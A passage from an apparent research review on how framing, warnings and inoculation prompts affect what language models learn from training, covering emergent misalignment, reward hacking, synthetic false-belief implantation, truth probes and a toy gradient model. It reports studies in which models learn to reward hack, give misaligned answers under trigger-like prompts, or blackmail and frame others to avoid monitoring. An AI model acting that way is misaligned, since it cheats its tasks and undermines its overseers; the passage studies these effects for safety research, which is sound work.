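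The formula also explains a side effect. When Wichers and colleagues wanted a model to learn empathy but not playfulness, asking for playful replies during training kept it from learning either. Playful replies tend to be empathetic too, so the request also made the model more empathetic and left it less empathy to learn.

A request works only if the model knows what the request implies. Tan and colleagues showed this with a small Qwen model, which they first taught that "Alice" answers in German and "Bob" in Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", which kept German from spreading to Bob. Without the first stage, the same prompt gave no protection. The effect was weaker in a variant where Alice wrote in capitals. These results suggest that a fiction label could inoculate a model only against content that the label already leads it to expect. The words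 "a novel" may lead it to expect invented people and dialogue, but are unlikely to lead it to expect a specific claim, such as Ed Sheeran winning a sprint.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, provide further evidence that a prompt can't inoculate against something it can't elicit. They trained a model on French text written in a letter-shifting cipher, hoping it would learn French but not the cipher. Before this training, the model couldn't use the cipher on request, and a prompt asking for the cipher didn't stop the model from learning it. They then attached a separate adapter that had already learned the cipher, kept its weights frozen while they trained a new adapter on the French text, and discarded it afterward. The model learned French without reliably acquiring the cipher. An invented fact is also unknown to the model before training, but Riché and colleagues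 did not test facts.

### The trait can come back

An inoculated model usually still learns something about the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues brought back misalignment in their insecure-code models with the system prompt "You are evil", which closely resembles the training prompt. More surprisingly, the prompts "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also brought it back to some degree.

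In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on several datasets. Prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment even if they were harmless or had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but did not disappear when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning.

The same thing happens with more natural frames. Earlier work had found no wider misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching purposes. Tan and colleagues added the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" and got misaligned answers a small fraction of the time. The original model gave none with that prompt, so the prompt alone does not explain them.

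Adding good examples to the training data has a similar limitation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chats. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. A test without such a prompt would have missed almost all of the misalignment.

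These results complicate the idea that content stays tied to its frame, because the tie may depend on the frame's superficial features rather than its meaning. If facts behaved the same way, a model might reproduce content it learned under the label "this is false" when it sees the label "this is true".

### Transcripts that carry a warning

Mayne and colleagues tested a warning against bad behaviour by generating chats in which the assistant misbehaves and adding a statement at the start of each that the model should not respond this way. They trained the model on these as plain text documents rather than in the chat format. They then asked it about the kinds of misbehaviour in the transcripts, about the topics usually used to detect emergent misalignment, and for practical advice that could be dangerous if wrong.

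Qwen3-30B-A3B became misaligned about as often after training on chats that included a warning against the behaviour they showed as after training on the same chats without the warning. The effect was strongest on questions similar to the training examples. It did not appear in every model, so the evidence is less consistent than the evidence for false facts. Still, the Qwen result shows that a model can learn a behaviour despite a warning against it in the training text.

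A researcher who worked on inoculation prompting tested disapproving frames in January 2026, using more realistic reward hacks. Anthropic had earlier found that models told not to hack during reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for their own attempts) became more misaligned once they learned to hack anyway. The researcher expected the same result from fine-tuning on written examples. But calling the hacks undesirable made no meaningful difference, and saying that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them seemed to reduce misalignment slightly. The researcher's best guess is that the model found the extreme wording implausible, which made the whole prompt seem less real.

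In the same experiments, simple requests to hack, a kind of approving frame, did not prevent misalignment from these more realistic examples. Only a long prompt, close to the one used to generate the dataset, removed it completely. The researcher suspects that a short request contains too little information about a complicated behaviour for the model to identify what the examples have in common.

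### Why warnings fail where requests succeed

Another researcher's essay on the analogy with *Negation Neglect* describes imperfect inoculation, neglected warnings and leaky backdoors as the same failure. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns to show only when its prompt contains a trigger. In all three cases, text accompanying a training example should limit what the model learns from it, but the model may later behave as if that text had been absent.

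People who train backdoors usually include examples with neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and the essay suggests doing the same for inoculation. The experiments with claims in tags support this, because ordinary examples without tags seemed to help keep those claims conditional on the tags. But the experiments on conditional misalignment are a reason for caution, because good examples without the trigger can hide a behaviour that the trigger still brings out.

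The essay acknowledges a difficulty with the analogy. If the failures have the same cause, it is odd that warnings on false documents usually have almost no effect while inoculation prompts usually work fairly well.

One of the researchers behind *Negation Neglect* replied that the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Tests of inoculation often measure how far training spreads, for example from insecure code to general malice, while tests of negation measure whether the model learned the content of its training documents. On this view, a model trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt should still get better at writing insecure code, and a warning on a transcript might limit how far the behaviour spreads without removing the behaviour itself. That would also explain why the warnings had the least effect on questions close to the training examples.

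The researcher was unsure whether inoculated models keep writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues had found that they do, which supports the reply. But the reply can't be the whole explanation, because some inoculation prompts suppress content that is in the training answers. Every training answer in the first experiment was in Spanish, but the inoculated model still answered in English. Wichers and colleagues also reduced the same kind of hacking that their training solutions demonstrated.

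A better explanation may be that an inoculation prompt keeps the model from learning whatever the prompt elicits. A request to be malicious elicits malice, so the model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious, and the model fails to learn Spanish when the prompt asks for Spanish. A warning elicits neither, and may even make the original model less likely to produce the text that follows. The bracket in the formula is then at least as large as it would be without a frame.

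This would also fit the experiments in which a false claim stayed tied to a prompt that described it. But if a warning enlarges the bracket, it should make misalignment worse than no warning does, and misalignment did not increase in this way in the January experiments. The detailed warnings on false documents also mentioned the claims they denied, which should have made those claims easier to predict.

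The training format may explain part of that difference. In their Qwen experiments, Tan and colleagues computed the loss only on the assistant's replies, so the model never learned to produce the request. When a warning is part of a document and the loss covers it, the model also learns to write the warning, including any description of the false claim. Researchers could test this directly by putting the same warning either in a masked prompt or inside the document and comparing how much the model learns in each case.

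Another experiment shows that the attitude expressed in a prompt can matter less than its subject. GPT-4.1 can acquire a preference for owls when trained on lists of numbers generated by a model that has that preference. Tan and colleagues found that the training prompt "You hate owls" prevented this about as well as prompts expressing love for owls, while a prompt about loving birds did not. They suspect that the model mainly learns to give the word "owl" more prominence. This may apply only to such number lists, but it is another case in which a negatively worded prompt worked because it mentioned the relevant subject.

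### Part of the benefit comes from changing the prompt

An inoculated model, unlike an ordinary one, is trained with a request for the trait and then tested with a different prompt. The change of prompt alone could make the trait appear less often, if the model has learned to show it only with the training prompt. In the formula, this conditionalization would lower $k$ and leave the bracket unchanged.

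In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) tested for this in seven set-ups based on the two original papers. In some runs they replaced the request with an irrelevant statement, such as that honey never spoils. In others they used up to several thousand rewordings of the request, so that the model could not rely on one fixed string.

Irrelevant statements suppressed some traits in most set-ups, occasionally as much as real inoculation prompts did. In the insecure-code experiment, one such statement considerably reduced the wider misalignment. Even training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" lowered misalignment, compared with using "You are a helpful assistant" for both. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, however, irrelevant statements made the traits generalize better.

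Fixed inoculation prompts also often suppressed traits the researchers wanted to keep. Rewording the prompt usually restored these traits, but in most cases some or all of the unwanted trait returned too. With insecure code, rewording eliminated the benefit. This suggests that much of the benefit in that set-up came from the fixed wording itself, although rewording might also have weakened real inoculation.

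Another confound arises when a prompt asks for exactly what the training answers contain. The model can then already predict those answers well, so it has little left to learn. Riché and Warncke argue that such a prompt blocks learning in general, of good traits as well as bad ones.

They conclude that conditionalization explains part of the measured benefit of inoculation in at least some set-ups, but they can't say how much. Most of their comparisons used one training run per condition and fairly weak models. They still think inoculation, when it works well, mainly affects the trait it describes.

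This finding makes it more puzzling that labels on false documents fail to stop models believing them. If an irrelevant sentence about honey can make a behaviour conditional, a fixed warning on every document might have made a false belief conditional too. As in the experiment with medical textbooks, the reason may be that a question about a fact already contains the cue for recalling it, whereas few questions specifically prompt malice or capital letters.

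### Approval taught in advance

An inoculation prompt has to accompany the training examples. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether a developer could get the same protection by teaching the model beforehand that the behaviour is acceptable. They first finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that it could pass only by cheating.

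The documents seemed to work at first. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view when challenged, and approved more of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack, it became broadly misaligned. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for models that learned to hack without the documents. The scores combined an automated audit with tests in which a model could frame a colleague or blackmail someone to avoid monitoring.

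Saying in the prompt that hacking was acceptable did prevent wider misalignment. Models trained with such prompts scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. Learning from documents that hacking was acceptable therefore did not have the same effect as having that statement in the prompt, even though the model could repeat it when asked.

Some of the extra misalignment was present before reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail test. When Jose and Stastny left that test out, they still found more misalignment than in ordinary hacking models. They suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between reward hacking and misalignment, and that this outweighed the reassurance.

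Synthetic documents could affect later learning when they created a new association. Jose and Stastny trained another copy of Llama on about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. After this model learned to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical choices much more often. Neither the documents nor learning to hack had this effect alone. Existing associations may be harder to change than new ones are to create, but the experiments covered only one base model and one training environment. Larger or more specific sets of documents might have a stronger effect.

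### Stories about well-behaved AI

Invented stories can influence a model's behaviour without making it believe the events happened. Tice and colleagues tested this in pretraining with nearly 15 million synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The documents included science fiction passages, film plot summaries, research papers and news articles. In one set the AI chose the responsible action, and in the other it chose the harmful one. Each set made up about 1% of its model's training data.

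The researchers then gave the models two possible actions and asked which an AI assistant would take. One question was whether it would design its successor to follow the developers' goals or its own. On questions about the same situations as the documents, the model without added documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding stories and articles about responsible AI reduced this to 9%. On questions about situations left out of the documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

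Documents about harmful AI had a much smaller effect. They raised the rate from 45% to 51% in familiar situations and did not change it in new ones. Removing most existing text about AI, including text about fictional villains such as HAL 9000, lowered the rate to 31%. Adding positive examples therefore helped more than removing negative ones.

The effect of the positive documents survived later training on conversations and preferences. With a system prompt for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on them chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about harmful AI also did better than the ordinary one after the later training, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target.

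These results show that invented examples can shape a model's behaviour, but they do not isolate the effect of fiction. Tice and colleagues' main comparison does not separate stories from papers and news articles, or labelled stories from unlabelled ones. A fiction label may also affect behaviour less than it affects factual beliefs, because a model can copy an AI character's behaviour even if it has learned that the character is invented.

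The tests were simple choices between two actions. Jose and Stastny point to later work at OpenAI in which the benefits of similar training often disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training. Tice and colleagues also found that their positive documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment, which agrees with the result in *Shallow Beliefs*.

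## How deep the absorbed content goes

A model that names Ed Sheeran as the 100 metres champion may believe the claim the way it believes other facts, may have learned only to repeat a sentence, or may be playing along with a story it would abandon when challenged. Slocum and colleagues call a belief deep if the model uses it in tasks that don't mention it, keeps it under scrutiny and argument, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

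Researchers have mostly tested how deeply models absorb false content by training them on unlabelled documents. For documents with warnings, Slocum and colleagues reported results on open questions, multiple choice and the comparison of two full accounts, but not on debate, critique or internal probes. *Negation Neglect* and Penman also used labelled documents, and both tested whether models did more than repeat a sentence. The other training experiments in this section used only unlabelled documents, so they show how deeply a model can absorb false content, but not whether a label makes the absorption shallower.

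### Pressure, argument and longer reasoning

The models that Slocum and colleagues trained by SDF did more than repeat the 24 implanted claims. They used most of the claims when they wrote code or gave advice, though they used egregious ones much less often. They also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

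To find out whether the models were only playing along, the researchers put them under three kinds of pressure:

- A system prompt told the model that it was "just finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense and first principles.
- The model had to find what was false in a text that agreed with the implanted claim.
- Over four turns of debate, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions and tried to change the model's mind.

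For comparison, the researchers gave the original Llama model a system prompt that argued for the claim. They had Claude write 20 such prompts and used the most effective one. This prompted model is a useful control because it outputs the claim as true without any change to its weights.

The system prompt about false training lowered belief only slightly in the SDF models, but substantially in the prompted ones. SDF models usually failed to find the falsehood in the text unless the claim was among the least plausible. In debate, the SDF models mostly kept their position and often tried to convince Claude, while the prompted models often conceded.

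One of the claims was that Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, which they rejected. Even after the warning about false training, the SDF model reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model corrected itself. In the published debate, the SDF model answered each objection with more detail about turnout in rural counties. But Claude questioned whether so narrow a margin could have had such immediate legal effects, and never stated that the amendment had failed. The debate therefore tested whether the model could defend a coherent story more than whether it would give up the story when told the real result.

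Direct evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned the full true account, the SDF models' belief fell substantially. This doesn't necessarily mean the belief was shallow, because the original Llama model was swayed about as strongly when the search returned the false account. Both the SDF models and the original relied heavily on authoritative sources in the prompt.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer, including instructions to think in up to 30 steps or to simulate a full working day of thought. None consistently lowered its belief in them. The model switched between the false claim and the truth during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on plausible ones. In one answer it acknowledged that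 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

The experiment stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training for reasoning doesn't encourage models to question their own beliefs. If so, a model trained to question them might do better.

### Truth probes

A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Given the activations $h$ at the last token of a statement, it computes

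$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $w$ and $b$ come from training on statements of known truth. The appeal is that a model could learn to assert a claim while its activations still marked the claim as false.

Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the implanted claims. They counted an implant as successful only when the probe classified the false claim as true and its true counterpart as false. SDF passed this test for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones.

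The prompted models also passed this probe, although they had abandoned the claims under pressure. The probe therefore can't distinguish a lasting belief from temporary acceptance of a prompt.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any single direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. They included the implanted true claims to keep the probe from simply detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents.

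This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including those that contradict basic knowledge. It failed on all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and on three of the five about earlier events. For these plausible claims, the researchers found no general difference between the implanted falsehoods and real knowledge.

The probe's success does not prove that the model disbelieved the claim. To see what the probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues broke its direction down with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into more interpretable features. Some features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, but others responded to how conventional a text sounded, probably because the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" more than ordinary web text did.

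Another group of features responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as different laws of physics. The model may therefore represent some implanted claims partly as hypotheticals, even though the documents presented them as fact. If a fiction label has any effect inside the model, it might strengthen these features. Running the same analysis on a model trained on labelled documents would test this.

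### The Jacobian-lens readout

Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief in a different way. Their Jacobian lens translates activations in the middle of a model into the words those activations point towards, whether or not the model ever writes them. For each layer $l$ they fitted a matrix $J_l$ that approximates how the activations $h_l$ affect the model's final layer. They then computed scores for every word in the vocabulary,

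$$s_l = W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l),$$

where norm and $W$ are the model's own last steps for turning activations into word scores. The falsity readout is the number of words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" among the ten highest-scoring words, averaged over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. The list had 15 English and 35 Chinese words, since Qwen's activations point to words in both languages.

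The researchers placed a claim in the special tag of the system prompt and took the readout just after it. They compared the original model, models trained by ordinary SDF on one claim each, and the prompt-conditioned model, which they had trained to accept whatever claim the tag contains.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
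| Single-claim SDF | The false claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Single-claim SDF | Another false claim | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned | True | 0.010 |

The original model's activations clearly marked false claims as false. After SDF, that signal disappeared for the claim in the training documents but not for other falsehoods. In the prompt-conditioned model, it disappeared for any claim inside the tag. A readout taken while the models wrote their answers showed the same pattern, and fitting a separate lens to each trained model did not change the result.

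Differences in the readout between models also matched differences in their behavior. The researchers told each model twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim. The original model still asserted the claim at the end of 0.6% of conversations, and the prompt-conditioned model did so in 47%. But within the prompt-conditioned model, the readout did not predict which claims the model would still assert after the two rebuttals. A version trained further to stop citing the tag still asserted the claim in 55% of conversations, and it did so less often for claims with a higher readout.

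A low readout can have causes other than belief. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the readout was 1.74 in the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 after prompt-conditioned training. The training had weakened the signal for falsehoods in the system prompt generally. The English words on the list concern error and confusion, and none means "fictional", so a model that had stored the claim as part of a story might also produce a low readout.

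### Real or fictional?

Training on confident documents about things that don't exist could blur a model's sense of what is real. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking Qwen3-8B whether a named thing is real or fictional, and measuring which of the two words it would write next. For an entity $e$, its confidence that $e$ is real is

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}.$$

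The researchers used 24 well-known fictional entities, such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader, and 24 they invented themselves, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River. They paired each with a real counterpart of the same kind, such as Hogwarts with Eton College and orrenite with olivine. The figures for single-claim SDF are averages over 25 models.

| Entities | Original model | Single-claim SDF | Prompt-conditioned model |
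|---|---|---|---|
| Known fiction | 0.002 | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| Real counterparts of known fiction | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| Invented | 0.008 | 0.343 | 0.116 |
| Real counterparts of invented entities | 0.946 | 0.963 | 0.958 |

Every model's confidence in real things stayed high. It was between 0.946 and 0.963 for the real counterparts of the invented entities, and higher for the counterparts of known fiction. The models also still recognized famous fiction. But training on a single false claim raised their average confidence in invented names from 0.008 to 0.343.

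Pretraining already teaches a model that Hogwarts is fictional, and 10,000 documents about something else do little to change that. Pretraining teaches it nothing about orrenite, so it has to guess from the name, and SDF seems to shift that guess towards "real". The prompt-conditioned model shifted less, even though it was trained on over a thousand false claims. It may have learned to accept unfamiliar things as real mainly when the tag describes them.

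The training documents presented their claims as true, so the test doesn't show whether fiction labels would prevent this shift. Repeating the test with labelled documents would be easy, both for the entities the documents describe and for unrelated invented ones.

### From answers to decisions

A false claim does more damage if the model acts on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) compared models' answers with their decisions. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 unframed false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained control models on the same number of true statements.

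The decision came from a guessing game with eight cities, including the true capital and the false one from training. The model answered seven questions from a fixed program, each on whether the capital was among four named cities. The program then picked the city that best fit the answers. The correct answers for any two cities differed on four of the questions, so one wrong answer couldn't change the outcome. The program contained no information about capitals, so any change in its choices came from the model's answers.

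When the researchers compared the true and false capitals directly, the trained models preferred the false one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, however, the false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the control models.

The game's tolerance for error explains part of this gap, but the gap appears even in single answers. On a question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model leaned towards the false capital on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls. The model had learned to complete a sentence with "Berlin" much more thoroughly than it had learned to reason as if Berlin were the capital.

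Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that models used implanted claims widely. The training text is a likely reason for the difference. Slocum and colleagues used long documents that described each claim's consequences, and the variety of these documents helped models use the claims in indirect reasoning. Tian and Rizoiu used short statements built from templates. A novel is more like the long documents in that it develops the consequences of its premises at length.

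A correct answer did not guarantee a correct decision either. With 500 statements per country, the smallest model still assigned the true capital a higher log-probability in 15 of 33 cases, but the average lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 per token. These 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

Correcting the models afterwards had mixed results. In one set of runs, false statements had replaced the true ones. Further training on the true statements restored the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the models scored only 10.8% in the game, where random guessing would score 12.5%. Control models with the same further training scored 88.4%. The corrected models had lost the ability to answer the game's questions consistently. They rarely chose the false capital, so they weren't still acting on the old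 belief. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as false and true accounts do in ordinary web text, the corrected models scored 82.7%.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a Qwen3.5 model on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson. In fact, police had taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit deliberately. After training on the posts, the model asserted in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the figure of 183, so a test that looked for that exact number would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

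*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested SDF on factory farming, gig work and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the model's sentiment when it answered questions directly about these topics, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behavior on downstream tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did affect a downstream task. The study's summary mentions neither false content nor frames, so the results are evidence about how far the effects of SDF extend, not about labels. The study also measured attitudes, which may carry over to tasks less readily than a specific fact the task requires, such as an oven temperature.

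### Models that confirm two versions

A model can also believe a false claim while still believing the true one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models from four families invented facts, such as which drug cures a made-up disease. They then rewrote the training sentences with a different answer and continued training. When asked an open question, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they often confirmed the old answer as well as the new one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

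None of the new sentences stated that the old answer was wrong, so training on them did not teach the models to reject it. A frame does include such a statement, but the experiments with warnings show that models often fail to apply it. In the correction experiment in *Negation Neglect*, documents denied Sheeran's victory and also named Noah Lyles as the winner. Some models might therefore have come out of training confirming either man as the winner when asked.

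The ability to confirm an answer also appeared earlier in training than the ability to produce it, and it lasted longer when Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts. A model that has stopped producing a false claim may therefore still agree with it when a user suggests it. Testing with only open questions would miss this, so a label could appear to work even though the model would still confirm the claim.

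### Why role-play remains hard to rule out

A model's beliefs can depend on the prompt in ways that look much like acting. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, researchers at Google DeepMind told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different AI model. Gemini kept to this identity so firmly that the researchers think the prompt changed what it believed about itself. Yet when prompts put Gemini in far-fetched scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. The Qwen identity was also much less persistent when Gemini was told to pretend to be Qwen than when it was simply told that it was Qwen.

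They warn that SDF does not escape this problem. Testing an implanted belief requires the same kinds of questions as testing any other belief, and the model's answers may still reflect a role or the particular prompt. People reveal their beliefs partly through actions that serve known desires, but it is unclear what desires a language model has, if any, and in a plain conversation its only actions are what it writes. The researchers suspect that how stable a belief is across prompts depends mostly on its content, not on how the model acquired it. This fits the finding that plausible claims withstand pressure better than egregious ones.

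Raising the stakes can provide some evidence of whether a model believes a claim or is only pretending to. Slocum and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a false answer would cause real harm, to give a model trained to avoid harm a reason to stop pretending. They compared SDF models with an ordinary Llama model told to pretend the claim was true. On subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF models did. A model that had learned a claim as fiction should also drop it in these scenarios, so this is a promising test for framed documents. However, the SDF models in this comparison had trained on documents without a frame.

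## Why next-token training may not discount framed content

The training loss allows a model to keep the Sheeran story tied to its warning, but does not require this.

### What the loss leaves open

Suppose a document consists of a frame $f$, such as a warning that the story is fabricated, followed by tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$ that convey the claim. Its loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(f) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(c_t \mid f, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}).$$

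Every claim token comes after the frame, so the loss falls when the model gets better at predicting the claim given the frame. The loss does not include the probability of the claim without the frame, which is what we measure by asking an ordinary question about the race. A model that has learned a conditional solution, in which the claim is likely only after the frame, can therefore have the same loss as one that has learned an unconditional solution, in which the claim is likely everywhere.

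Mayne and colleagues showed that a real model can learn to predict documents labelled as false without believing their claim. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on documents reporting that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, with denials around every relevant sentence. They added 150 open-ended questions about the claim to the training data. The answers, sampled from the original model, either denied the eruption or did not mention it. The trained model still rejected the claim in conversation, and its loss on held-out documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12. Training on the documents alone also brought the loss to 1.12, but made the model believe the claim.

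That figure is an average over every token in a long document, and few of those tokens depend on whether the eruption happened, so rounding could hide a slight advantage for one solution. Still, the loss favours one solution only weakly, if at all. The outcome must therefore depend largely on the starting weights, how the optimiser updates them and what else is in the training data.

### A toy example

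A model with only two weights can illustrate how gradient descent might divide its learning between the two solutions, though it does not represent the experiments.

Let the log-odds of the claim be

$$z = a + s\,b,$$

so that its probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The weight $a$ is always active. The weight $b$ is active only under the frame, and $s$ is the strength of the frame's signal. Without the frame, the log-odds are just $a$. The loss on a framed claim is $-\log p$, and its gradients are

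$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -s\,(1-p).$$

Each step of gradient descent changes $b$ by $s$ times as much as it changes $a$. If $a$ rises by $\Delta$, then $b$ rises by $s\Delta$ and $z$ rises by $(1+s^2)\Delta$. The change in $a$ therefore accounts for a share $1/(1+s^2)$ of the change in $z$, and it also affects answers without the frame.

If $a = -4$ and $b = 0$ at the start, the claim has a probability of 1.8% with or without the frame. Training until $z = 4$ raises $z$ by 8, so $a$ ends at $-4 + 8/(1+s^2)$.

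| Frame signal $s$ | Share landing on $a$ | Final $a$ | Probability with the frame | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.4 | 98% | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | −3.2 | 98% | 4% |

All three rows fit the framed documents equally well. When the signal is weak, the toy model gives the claim almost as high a probability without the frame as with it.

This split is one case of a more general result. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) analysed linear models with more weights than training examples, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. With a loss such as squared error, if gradient descent reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one closest to its starting point. In the toy example, every point on the line $a + sb = 4$ fits the documents, and training takes the shortest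 route to that line. For $s = 1$, that route is 5.7 units long. The purely conditional solution, which leaves $a$ at −4 and raises $b$ to 8, is 8 units from the start.

The result also depends on the starting value of $a$. For $s = 1$, $a$ always ends halfway between its starting value and 4. An implausible claim that starts at −8 ends with an unframed probability of 12%, while a fairly plausible one that starts at −1 ends at 82%. Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which short warnings lowered belief only in egregious claims. The similarity is weak support for the toy example, because many other mechanisms would also make implausible claims harder to implant.

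### What makes a frame's signal strong

The quantity $s$ has a rough counterpart in a real network. Consider a single layer whose inputs stay fixed during training. An update that makes the claim more likely is proportional to $h_f$, the activations at the point in the document where the model predicts the claim. If the activations are $h_0$ when someone asks an unframed question, the share of the change that carries over is

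$$\frac{h_0 \cdot h_f}{h_f \cdot h_f}.$$

With $h_f = (1, s)$ and $h_0 = (1, 0)$, this is again $1/(1+s^2)$. A frame is strong in this sense only if it greatly changes the activations when the model predicts the claim. When the model predicts "gold", its activations probably depend much more on the nearby words about Sheeran and the 100 metres than on a warning, even one that might change a human reader's whole attitude to the article. Those nearby words also appear in the question.

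Work on image classifiers and simpler networks suggests that this kind of difference can matter more than how well a feature predicts the right answer. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictiveness from its availability, meaning how easily the network picks it up. Deep networks relied on available features more than an optimal classifier would, sometimes at the expense of more predictive ones. In a set of framed documents, the frame and the subject matter are always both present, so the frame isn't more predictive in a way that could make up for being less available.

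Findings on inoculation prompting also fit the link to activations. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested which prompts bring a suppressed behaviour back, using two behaviours and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Prompts worked better when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one it had during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The results are correlational, so they don't show that the similar state causes the behaviour.

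In the toy example, such a prompt would partially activate the frame's weight, $b$. After training with $s = 3$, the claim has a probability of 4% without the frame, but 60% when a prompt activates $b$ at half strength. A frame can therefore look effective on ordinary questions and still fail when a question resembles the training documents.

### Examples without the frame

The toy model above is never trained on the claim's subject without the frame. Suppose we pair each framed example with an unframed one that gives the true answer. The loss on the unframed example is $-\log(1-p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the probability the model gives the claim without the frame. This loss pushes $a$ down without affecting $b$.

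For $s = 1$ and very small steps, $a$ at first rises anyway, because the model is still bad at predicting the framed claim and the true answer is already likely. The unframed probability climbs to about 17%. The unframed examples then push $a$ back down, and $b$ accounts for the rest of the rise in the framed claim's probability. By the time the framed claim reaches 98%, the unframed probability has fallen to about 3%, compared with 50% when there are no unframed examples.

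The extra examples have this effect because they contain the true answer to the same question. Text about other subjects would not change $a$. That fits Penman's runs, in which negations failed even though half of the training data was unrelated to the claim. It also fits the Vesuvius experiment, where 150 questions on the right subject were enough to keep the model from adopting the belief.

Sutradhar and Roger found a partial exception. The ordinary instructions in their training data were mostly unrelated to the false claims, but seemed to help keep those claims tied to the tag. Their model trained on about a thousand claims, so part of what $a$ represents may have been common to all of them, such as a general readiness to assert surprising things. Unrelated examples could limit that shared part. The toy example can't represent this effect because it has only one claim.

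### Denials, corrections and distance

An annotated negation leaves the claim's own words unchanged, so training still makes those words more likely. Local negation changes the words the model learns to predict, so in "Ed Sheeran did not win" it learns to predict "not" after "did". Training then moves both weights towards the denial, and it no longer matters how the change is divided between them.

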